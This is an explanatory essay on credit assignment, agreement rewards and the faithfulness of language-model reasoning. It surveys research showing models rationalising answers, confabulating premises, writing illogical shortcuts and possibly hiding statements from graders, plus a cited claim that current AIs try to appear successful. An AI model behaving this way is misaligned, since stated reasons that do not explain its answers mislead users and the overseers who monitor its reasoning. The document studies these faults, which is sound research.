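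Sutton and Barto conclude that minimising the Bellman error is "a misstep". They prefer *gradient-TD* methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009. When estimates are weighted sums of features, these methods follow the true gradient of an objective that measures the size of the average temporal-difference update. This objective is zero exactly where temporal-difference learning would stop moving, so the direction of adjustment is built into it. Using the full derivative is therefore not harmful in itself, but it distorts the estimates for B and C when the objective rewards agreement between estimates regardless of which one changes. Gradient-TD methods need about twice the computation and a second set of learned numbers. On Baird's seven-state example, they were stable but still far from the true values after 1,000 steps. In 2018, Sutton and Barto considered the area unsettled.

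### Passing credit to the parts that earned it

An agent may take the decisive action at step 12 and see the payoff only at step 32. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit assignment as the problem of associating actions with their long-term consequences. Researchers are still working on this problem for language models, which are often trained with an *outcome reward*, one that depends only on the final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) covers 69 papers on working out which reasoning step or tool call was responsible for such a result.

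*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019), the fifth post in the *Partial Agency* sequence, defines the problem more broadly as how to turn feedback on a whole strategy into improvements to it. A strategy consists of interacting parts, which may be rules, people or connections in a network.

Demski's historical example is John Holland's work on *classifier systems*, which began in the 1970s. These programs consist of small rules that activate one another. Under Holland's "bucket brigade", a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some back to the rules that had activated it, which did the same in turn. But a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Such free riders could ruin the learning, whereas in Demski's account of prediction they were helpful because they undercut manipulators.

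A rival school evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a unit. This avoided the need to assign credit within a set, but it meant there was no learning during the task. Demski thought his own dispute about whether evolutionary algorithms bear on partial agency was similar. Backpropagation, which calculates gradients in neural networks, later passed credit back along a chain correctly, as the bucket brigade was meant to do, but it only works when there is a function to optimize.

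Demski argued that prediction supplies a gradient "for free", because a forecaster can always adjust its prediction towards what it observed. An agent learning to act doesn't know which of its actions earned a reward, or what the alternatives would have earned. He called this difference the gradient gap. One way to close it is *actor-critic* learning, in which a critic learns to predict value and an actor learns from the critic. If the predicted value rises after an action, the actor treats the action as good.

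A-split suggests a qualification to the claim about prediction. A critic that learns by temporal differences adjusts an estimate partly towards another of its own estimates, not only towards what it observes. Experience shows how far apart the two estimates are, but the learning rule determines which one changes.

Demski connects this arrangement to partial agency because it seems to need a protected layer for beliefs. One part of the system maximises accuracy and another maximises utility. If the second part could change the first to serve its own goal, it would corrupt the feedback it learns from. To someone who expects full agency, this looks like two agents with different goals. Demski pointed out an odd consequence: an agent that broke free of this structure would lose what had made it an agent. If training produces partial agents anyway, the design is not contradictory.

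He wasn't happy with it, though, because practical concerns should affect which things a system predicts and how much computing power it uses, and a strict separation prevents this.

By then he had gone further than in the first post and conjectured that no learning scheme rewards full agency. The conjecture would follow if learning to act always required predictions, learned or built in, and if relying on predictions always made an agent myopic in some way. He did not claim high confidence in the conjecture, and he labelled the post "slightly crazy".

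Readers of the original version offered *policy gradient* methods as a counterexample to the claim that predictions are needed. These methods give every action credit for all the reward that comes after it. Bad actions sometimes get undeserved credit, but the errors average out over many repetitions. Demski partly accepted the counterexample, but he thought these methods probably work only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations, which might take far too long to recur in the real world.

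His own counterexample was evolution, which improves behaviour without predicting anything, because reproductive success is itself the feedback. But an animal can't use that feedback to learn during its own life, since the process depends on some animals dying.

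## A language model rewarded when its reasoning and answer agree

A language model that reasons before it answers first writes the reasoning text, given the question, and then writes the answer, given the question and the reasoning. The probability of the whole output is the product of two factors:

p(reasoning, answer | question) = p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

Agreement pressure, the reward for a match between the two, can act on either factor. Policy gradient training, which developers commonly use for such models, changes both. The model produces an output and gets a reward R, and training then changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) in proportion to

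R × [∇ log p(reasoning | question) + ∇ log p(answer | question, reasoning)]

Each ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the probability of that piece of text fastest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the same R multiplies both terms. So a reward for agreement makes the reasoning more likely, and the answer more likely after that reasoning, with the same update whether they agree on something true or false.

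The model is scored on agreement, and it can raise that score by changing either its reasoning or its answer. People usually want a partial agent that raises the score only by changing its answer to fit its reasoning. This application of Demski's idea is an inference. *Partial Agency* does not discuss reasoning text, and *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), his post about OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, does not mention partial agency.

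### Two ways to agree

Suppose a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Is the coat now cheaper than at the start, or the same price? If the coat started at 100, its price rises to 120 and then falls by 24 to 96, so it is cheaper. It would be unsound to reason that the two changes cancel out.

A certain model writes sound reasoning 60% of the time, but it has a strong inclination to answer "the same". After sound reasoning it answers "cheaper" only 30% of the time. After unsound reasoning it answers "the same" 95% of the time. In 100 outputs, the average numbers are:

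| | Answers "cheaper" (right) | Answers "the same" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 18 | 42 |
| Unsound reasoning | 2 | 38 |

The reasoning and the answer agree in 18 + 38 = 56 outputs, and the answer is right in 18 + 2 = 20.

If training changes only the answers, until they always follow the reasoning, agreement reaches 100% and accuracy rises to 60%. If training changes only the reasoning, until it is always unsound, the model gives the wrong answer that matches its reasoning 95% of the time, so agreement is 95% and accuracy falls to 5%. A reward for agreement would be almost the same for both models, despite the large difference in accuracy.

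Let s be the chance of sound reasoning, u the chance that the right answer follows it, and v the chance that the matching wrong answer follows unsound reasoning. The chance of agreement is su + (1 − s)v, which changes with s at the rate u − v. The model is rewarded 30% of the time after sound reasoning and 95% of the time after unsound reasoning, so the rate is −0.65 and training makes sound reasoning rarer. The model tends to answer "the same" whatever reasoning it has written, so reasoning that supports "the same" is more likely to match the answer.

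If the model followed sound reasoning more reliably than unsound reasoning, u would be larger than v and the same reward would make sound reasoning more common. Whether rewarding agreement helps or harms therefore depends partly on the model's habits when training begins.

Usually both factors change at once. In a simple case, each of the three chances has its own adjustable parameter, measured in log-odds, and training follows the gradient of agreement in small steps. By the time agreement has risen from 56% to 84%, the model follows its sound reasoning 55% of the time instead of 30%, but it writes sound reasoning only 29% of the time. These changes nearly cancel, leaving accuracy at about 19%. When agreement reaches 95%, accuracy has fallen to about 12%. An engineer who tracked only agreement would see steady improvement. The result depends on the learning speeds, and accuracy would rise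 if the answers adapted much faster than the reasoning.

In A-split, the later estimate was known to be the better one, but a model's reasoning is not always better than its answer. If a model's answers were right 80% of the time and its reasoning was sound 60% of the time, making the answers follow the reasoning would lower accuracy to 60%.

The evidence is mixed on whether the reasoning or the answer is more reliable when the two disagree. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. On the MMVU benchmark, 18.4% of its outputs combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right answer. In these mismatches, the reasoning was correct about seven times as often as the answer.

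Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem in *GRPO-CARE*. They trained a model on videos of everyday tasks to choose a person's next action, and it often chose correctly even though its reasoning was incoherent. In one case, it suggested moving a golf ball to the tee and then answered "hit ball with club". They do not count how often the reasoning and the answer were each correct, but their description suggests that the answer should not always be changed to fit the reasoning.

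### Rewarding only the right answer

An outcome reward creates no agreement pressure because it does not depend on whether the answer matches the reasoning. In the coat example it initially favours sound reasoning, since sound reasoning is followed by a right answer 30% of the time and unsound reasoning only 5%. The pressure towards sound reasoning is the difference between these rates, u − (1 − v) = 0.25.

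But the model can also learn to answer "cheaper" regardless of what it has written. As it does, the difference shrinks, and once every answer is right, the reward no longer favours sound reasoning. If the reasoning had not changed, accuracy would be 100%, but the reasoning in 40% of outputs would still conclude that the coat costs the same, so agreement would be 60%.

Huang and colleagues also warn that when sound reasoning leads to a wrong answer, as in 42 of the 100 outputs above, an outcome reward makes both less likely. They think this pushes models towards shorter, more hedged reasoning, but they did not test this mechanism separately from others. In the coat example, the reward still favours sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning earns it more often than unsound reasoning does.

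They found that agreement declined when they took a model that had already learned from written examples of reasoning and trained it further with an outcome reward. Another model judged the outputs, and the share whose reasoning and answer agreed fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU. Human experts who checked 50 examples from each set also found a decline. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4% on MathVista but fell slightly on MMVU, from 61.3% to 60.8%, so only MathVista shows accuracy rising as agreement fell.

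Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning and answer agreed only 57.9% of the time after outcome training. They asked a different judge model whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, so their figure is not directly comparable.

Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current training methods reward faithful reasoning. NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes him as telling Quanta Magazine, "I would say the chances are not very high."

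### Reasons and rationalisations

Demski had made a similar criticism of outcome rewards in *o1 is a bad idea*. He argued that when a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text it writes is in some weak sense how it arrives at its answer. Its developers had not trained it to write text that cleverly prompts itself, and it basically processes its own reasoning as ordinary language, just as it processes text written by a person. So if the reasoning improves the answer, it probably does so through the meaning of the words.

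In contrast, o1's training "rewards any pattern which results in better answers". That pattern may be better reasoning, or it may be a turn of phrase that happens to steer the network toward better answers, whatever the words mean. So a higher score doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the answer. One commenter was more hopeful, and argued that models trained to reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives if their reasoning stayed faithful under this training.

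In February 2025 Demski wrote about a related problem, convincing but wrong output, which he called "slop". He complained about proofs that assume their conclusion. Such a proof agrees perfectly with its conclusion, so a reward for agreement would not penalize it. He wanted a "preference for reasons over rationalizations".

He thought training was making models more convincing faster than it made them truthful. Many people expected reasoning models to reverse this trend, but his experience suggested otherwise. He feared that an AI would persuade its developers to adopt inadequate safety measures, and that they would rely on these while building something much more powerful.

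Steven Byrnes, another researcher who writes about AI safety, objected that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work well. If its safety proposals sounded good but failed, he asked, why wouldn't its proposals for improving itself fail in the same way? He also doubted that less sloppy models would help safety in particular. In his view, the main obstacle to building dangerous AI is understanding complicated subjects correctly, so removing slop would also bring dangerous AI closer.

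Demski replied that the two kinds of proposal get different feedback. Developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model in the short run, and discard the many changes that don't. Long-term effects are harder to check, so the changes that only seem to work cause trouble later. He had watched a developer call a programming tool magic after trying a few simple examples, then lose most of his enthusiasm within hours. Demski expected later tools to impress people for days or weeks before the flaws showed. He accepted that work against slop would probably speed up AI development, but he assumed the leading companies would race ahead anyway and preferred that they do so with less sloppy models.

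Byrnes is right that nobody would mistake a model for a powerful one if it gave the correct answer 5% of the time on every subject. But developers may have answer keys for some questions and be able to judge only the coherence of the argument on others. Training could then make a model accurate on the first group and merely consistent on the second, and people would overlook the second problem because the model did well on the first group. How likely this is depends on how far habits learned on checkable questions carry over to the rest.

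Redwood Research's later essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar fault. It argues that current AIs try to appear successful at their tasks across many subjects, and attributes this more to habits that worked in training, "combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation", than to deliberate sabotage. The essay bases this on experience, not measurement, but it suggests that Demski's complaint was not limited to the models of early 2025.

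### Experiments with rewards for agreement

The simplest way to combine accuracy and agreement is to add a reward for each. *OS-Oracle* (2025) does this for models that judge actions in graphical user interfaces. Its total reward is

αR_acc + βR_format + γR_consistency

where the three parts reward a correct judgement, the required format, and a match between the reasoning and the judgement.

If wrong answers can also earn the third part of the reward, its weight can determine whether training initially favours sound reasoning. In the coat example, if a right answer earns 1 and agreement earns γ, the pressure towards sound reasoning is 0.25 − 0.65γ. Any γ above about 0.38 therefore makes sound reasoning rarer at the start of training, even though right answers are still rewarded.

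Huang and colleagues tried different amounts of reward for agreeing on a wrong answer. Their model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again from the same reasoning text after the researchers shuffle the options. The output earns an extra reward of 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is right, 0.3 if both are the same wrong option, and nothing if they are different wrong options.

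Compared with ordinary outcome training, this raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematical ones. Agreement between reasoning and answer, as the judge model scored it, rose to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU. The model also kept its choice after the shuffle in 74.6% of MMVU questions, up from 49.8%. The model trained only on written examples did so in 31.4%, apparently because those examples often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and the letter refers to a different option after the shuffle.

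Huang and colleagues varied the reward for reasoning and answer agreeing when the answer was wrong. Accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% with no such reward, 65.6% with a reward of 0.3 and 62.9% with 0.5. They suggest that a moderate reward stabilises learning by encouraging consistent reasoning while the other rewards push towards the right answer. The differences are small and come from a single benchmark, which is also used in the main results, so the best setting may look better than it is. But even the worst setting beat the 60.8% from ordinary outcome training. Some reward for agreeing on a wrong answer therefore did no obvious damage in this experiment, as long as right answers were rewarded much more.

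The training method may give even a small bonus a large effect on hard questions. Huang and colleagues used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are wrong, four earn 0.3 for agreement, and the rewards are otherwise equal. After the adjustment, those four score +1 and the others score −1, just as they would with a bonus of 1. So on questions the model never gets right, it learns only to make its reasoning and answer agree, and a smaller bonus would not prevent this.

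Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the bonus only to correct answers, so as not to reinforce "consistent-but-wrong" reasoning. A second copy of the model, which changes more slowly, reads the question and the reasoning and assigns a probability to the correct answer. If that probability is high enough compared with those for the other correct outputs in the group, the output gets an extra 0.5.

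Suppose a right answer in the coat example earns 1, or 1.5 if it follows sound reasoning. The pressure towards sound reasoning is then 1.5u − (1 − v), which starts at 0.40. Once every answer is right, the pressure is 0.5, whereas under a plain outcome reward it falls to zero. The bonus changes reasoning to fit an answer, which caused the damage before, but here the answer is known to be correct.

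Reasoning that states the right answer without supporting it might also earn the bonus, since the second copy could just repeat the answer. Chen and colleagues cap the probability at 0.95 to limit the model's incentive to raise it, but the cap applies equally whether the reasoning supports the answer or only states it.

They tested several variants on the same base model. Ordinary GRPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they dropped from their method. The table gives agreement, and accuracy on the hardest level of their benchmark, which has unfamiliar tasks and surroundings.

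| Training method in Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, hardest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus in proportion to the second copy's probability | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the second copy writes the right answer itself | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| Their chosen method | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Removing the penalty explains about half of the improvement in agreement and more than two thirds of the improvement in accuracy on this level. The bonus added a further 12.4 points of agreement and 2.1 points of accuracy. Choosing the method with the highest agreement would have lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the method that Chen and colleagues chose. They attribute this difference to random variation in the answers that the second copy wrote.

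In another approach, researchers choose in advance which side will change. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 neutrally worded questions and recorded its reasoning. They then added a misleading cue to each question, such as a user suggesting that a particular answer was correct, and trained the model to produce the recorded reasoning despite the cue. Because the recorded text stays fixed, training cannot close the gap between the two by making the neutral reasoning more biased. The cues pointed to random answers, some of them correct, so that the model would learn to ignore the cues rather than oppose them.

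Before training, the model chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. After training, the effect was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on the same kind of text without such cues. Across eight kinds of cue that were not in the training data, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. For one of these cues, the researchers planted a wrong answer in the model's own earlier reply, then asked it to explain itself. That effect fell only from 33 to 25 points, which suggests that training was less effective at stopping the model from defending an answer it had apparently already given.

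Chua and colleagues needed no answer key, but if the model's neutral reasoning was wrong, they trained it to repeat the mistake. Their main measure is how often a model gives the specific wrong answer the cue suggests, so it doesn't measure how many more answers were right. They also trained the model to match its reasoning under one prompt to its reasoning under another, rather than to match its reasoning to its own answer. Their results show that training towards a fixed target can reduce rationalisation, but they did not directly test the remedy that the two-factor analysis suggests.

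### Updating only the answer

That remedy is to drop the first term from the policy gradient update and keep

R × ∇ log p(answer | question, reasoning)

This puts a stop-gradient on the reasoning. In the coat example, a reward for agreement would teach the model to follow its reasoning, but not to write unsound reasoning more often. Accuracy would rise to 60% but no higher, because the 40% of outputs with unsound reasoning would now always have the wrong answer. Rewarding right answers instead could raise accuracy above 60%, but the model would learn to ignore unsound reasoning rather than correct it.

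The difficulty is that the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, with the same weights. An update to the answer changes those weights, and the weights also determine the reasoning. For a small step of size η, the log-probability of the reasoning changes by about

ηR × [∇ log p(answer | question, reasoning) · ∇ log p(reasoning | question)]

The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how much the two directions overlap. It is zero only if they are at right angles, and we have no general reason to expect them to be when the network uses the same weights for both. For example, if the model learns to conclude that the coat costs the same after arguing that the changes cancel, this could strengthen its general belief that such changes cancel. It might then write that argument more often.

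The stop-gradient still removes the incentive to change the reasoning to fit the answer. The reasoning can change as a side effect of the shared weights, which could make it better or worse. Shared weights also caused the runaway growth in the temporal-difference example with w and 2w.

Real models show evidence of such side effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that training on outputs has been observed to also affect the reasoning text, or chain of thought (CoT).

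### Separate models and separate grades

Using separate models for reasoning and answering would remove the shared weights. A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* mentions a version called "shoggoth-face", in which one model reasons and another turns the result into the reply users see. If the reward for a pleasing reply trains only the second model, the first is not trained to make its reasoning look good.

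Even with separate weights, the original problem returns if developers also reward the reasoning model when its text matches the final reply. It could also return, more slowly, if they try many pairs of models and keep the pairs that agree most, since some pairs will agree because their reasoning is convenient. The model that writes the reply may also ignore the reasoning, in which case the reasoning is honest but does not explain the reply.

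The same commenter thought such techniques would make models safer but less capable, and predicted that companies would move on to more capable models trained without them.

Developers can also grade each step of the reasoning on its own merits, which gives the reasoning a standard other than agreement with the answer. In the coat example, if this made all the reasoning sound but left the answering habits unchanged, accuracy would rise only from 20% to 30%, because the model would still give the right answer after sound reasoning only 30% of the time. Another commenter on Demski's post raised the possibility that o1's final answer might essentially ignore steps that had earned good grades. Developers therefore need to combine step grades with training on the answers. Once the reasoning is sound, even a reward for agreement would push towards the right answer.

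A grader who sees the final answer may judge the steps by whether they lead to it, which again rewards the model for making its reasoning agree with its answer. Hiding the answer helps, but graders can still mistake a bad argument for a good one. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on one set of exam questions contained reasoning that was biased by a cue but still coherent, meaning that it was logically valid and supported the answer. A grader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have approved much of this reasoning, since a valid argument can start from a premise that the model chose because of the cue. Their training lowered the share of such responses to 15.1%.

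Demski had earlier argued for feedback on how a system reaches its answers as well as on the answers, because people can sometimes see that a method is bad even when they can't fault its results. He wanted this feedback to cover the whole process, including any part of the system that judges the reasoning, because otherwise that part's faults would go uncorrected.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

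OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was not to grade the reasoning text. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good or matches the answer. Training can still change the reasoning, because a reward for the final answer multiplies both terms of the update. As with any outcome reward, the answers can become accurate while the reasoning remains unsound. Reasoning text can also conceal information or stand in for steps the model carries out internally, which Liu and colleagues treat as failures distinct from rationalisation.

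Companies have not always followed this practice. OpenAI discovered that the models grading outputs could read the reasoning text during part of its training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the recorded attempts. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the grades, and its score for how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake, the score was no different. Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the mistake had added about releasing the models.

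The remaining concern was that training could suppress rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to omit such statements without visibly changing the rest of its reasoning, so the overall score would not fall. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such statements. This is hard to rule out because even a tiny fraction of a large training run may contain more training than most experiments on the subject.

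The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the reasoning. Later models sometimes learn from the outputs of earlier ones and may inherit their faults. Training on final outputs also changes the reasoning. Either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

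## Experiments on whether a model's reasoning comes after its answer

Agreement pressure could teach a language model to fit its reasoning to its answer. Researchers have tested for this in real models by asking whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins, whether the reasoning text affects the answer, and whether training makes rationalisation more common. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, suppose a model can tell from the question alone that the coat in the earlier example ends up cheaper, and then writes out the correct arithmetic. Its reasoning is post-hoc, and deleting it would not change the answer, but both the reasoning and the answer are right. The reasoning would be a rationalisation if the model had chosen "cheaper" for some other reason, such as a habit of picking the first option, and then written the arithmetic to support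 it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed several tests that later researchers have adapted. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the answer had stopped changing by some point, they treated the rest of the reasoning as post hoc.

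The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One problem required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as the first test.

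If a model can answer a question without reasoning, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that its reasoning is bad. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, which left little for the reasoning to change. On AQuA, by contrast, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Reasoning can also change many answers while barely improving accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it changed the answer more often than on any task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

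Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model only needed more time to compute, but this did not improve accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests the model was using the meaning of the reasoning and not a code hidden in the phrasing. On most of the tasks they studied, larger models produced less faithful reasoning by these measures, perhaps because they can answer more questions without it. Lanham and colleagues noted that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, though it can be unfaithful in more ways.

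### Ignoring a planted mistake

Tests with planted mistakes have another problem. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ask what a helpful and honest model should do when given an easy question and reasoning that contains an error. It can give the right answer it would have given anyway, which contradicts the reasoning, or the wrong answer that follows from the reasoning. Most users would prefer the right answer, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

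The objection applies to part of a much larger test. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 12 models whose weights are public, and compared each output with the one the model produced without the planted argument.

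A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. First, in both outputs, the reasoning, explanation and answer had to take the same position, or the output had to identify the step that justified a change. Second, the planted argument had to change either the position of the model's reasoning or its final answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful.

Under the definition as written, a model fails the second condition if it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original argument and answer. Correcting a mistake is good judgement, so the 49.7% is not the share of answers that the models rationalised. However, Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency between parts of an output, which good judgement does not excuse. If a model argues for one option and chooses another without acknowledging the switch, its answer may be right,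 but the reasons it gives the reader support a different one.

A model may also learn to skip its reasoning because the reasoning it learned from was unreliable. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes experiments that varied how often the written steps in artificial training data contained errors. When errors were rare, the models relied on the steps. Above a certain error rate, they switched sharply to predicting the answer without them. Skipping unreliable steps can reduce wrong answers, but the written reasoning then no longer explains the answer.

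*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites a finding by Jia and Mu that models follow a corrupted step less often after reasoning training. This could mean that the models have become better at spotting errors, or that they rely less on their reasoning in general. Planting correct steps as well as wrong ones would help separate these explanations. A model that has become better at spotting errors should give up an initial wrong answer when a correct step contradicts it, while a model that ignores its reasoning would not.

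*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, it had usually favoured one answer strongly from the start. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial preference was weak. A test that treats unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning may therefore pick out the wrong questions.

### Giving the same answer to opposite questions

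Researchers can avoid the problem of planted mistakes by changing the question instead of the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. If a model gives the same answer to both questions and supports it with a different argument each time, something other than those arguments probably determined the answer.

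In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

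The full test had 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met all of these criteria:

- The share of right answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- Across the whole group of similar questions, such as those about which book is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
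- The question that the model got wrong more often was one where the right answer went against that leaning.

The last two criteria separate a systematic bias from ordinary ignorance. Among the 15 leading models of the time, the rates included the following:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
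| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs and comes from a version that could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before replying. The rate rose slightly when the researchers raised the limit to 64,000. Under the lower limit, the model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with more room it sometimes invented grounds for a yes or a no.

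The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, and different facts could lead to different answers without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to estimate how much this explains. For the typical model with enough cases to analyse, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but no change of argument. Another 18% involved a change of argument with the same facts, which differences in recall cannot explain. They also found that a model's internal state partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began, but described the evidence that the bias caused the reasoning as preliminary.

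These rates leave out most of what could count as rationalisation. The test can detect it only when it leads to contradictory answers, so a model that decided every answer in advance and was always right would score zero. A bias that shifted the share of right answers by 40 points would not count. The questions were factual comparisons between things with similar values, so the rates don't show how often a model rationalises when it gives advice or reviews a document. The models tested are also much older than the leading ones of late 2026.

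A second experiment by the same researchers found bad reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and looked only at solutions with correct answers. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n of 2 or more. The conclusion was right, but the text contained no such examination. The strongest models classified such steps as clearly illogical when asked to judge them in a separate conversation.

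For all three developers in this experiment, the thinking model used such shortcuts less often than the ordinary one. The researchers treated the rates as lower bounds. A shortcut is not always a rationalisation, since the model might have guessed or found a valid argument that it didn't write down.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model has an answer before it writes any reasoning, its internal state at that moment should contain some trace of the answer. Cox and colleagues looked for this trace in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason at length. They answered questions with two options, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible.

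The researchers recorded the numbers inside the network at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question with internal state x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A high score predicts a yes. The measure of success is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will answer with yes than to a randomly chosen question the model will answer with no. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

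The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the main experiments, were:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe worked best on tasks where reasoning didn't help the model. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the other four models had probe scores between 0.69 and 0.78, so a good part of the answer probably formed during the reasoning.

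A model can start with a clear preference for one answer and still give it up when its reasoning is changed. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the sports questions, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer 52% of the time, although the probe could usually predict its answer. When the researchers substituted a misleading argument in the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the probe had been nearly perfect on that task.

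To test whether the direction w affects the answer or only predicts it, the researchers added a multiple of w to the model's internal state at every token it wrote. This often reversed answers that had been correct, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. The difference was largest in the bigger models. Large random changes pushed the rate of reversals towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

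Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the reasoning that Gemma and Qwen produced before the reversed answers. Sometimes it contained a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Some reasoning had both faults, and this became more common as the researchers made the change stronger.

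Each of the two main patterns could also arise without an answer fixed in advance. The added direction might have produced the false premise, and the model might then have reasoned from it to the answer in the ordinary way. Where the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, the intervention may have directly changed the words of the answer, because the researchers applied it there too. They acknowledge this second possibility and suggest stopping the intervention before the answer begins. They reject the first because the answer sometimes changed without support from the text, but the two patterns may have different causes. The results are stronger evidence that the direction affects the answer than of how it does so.

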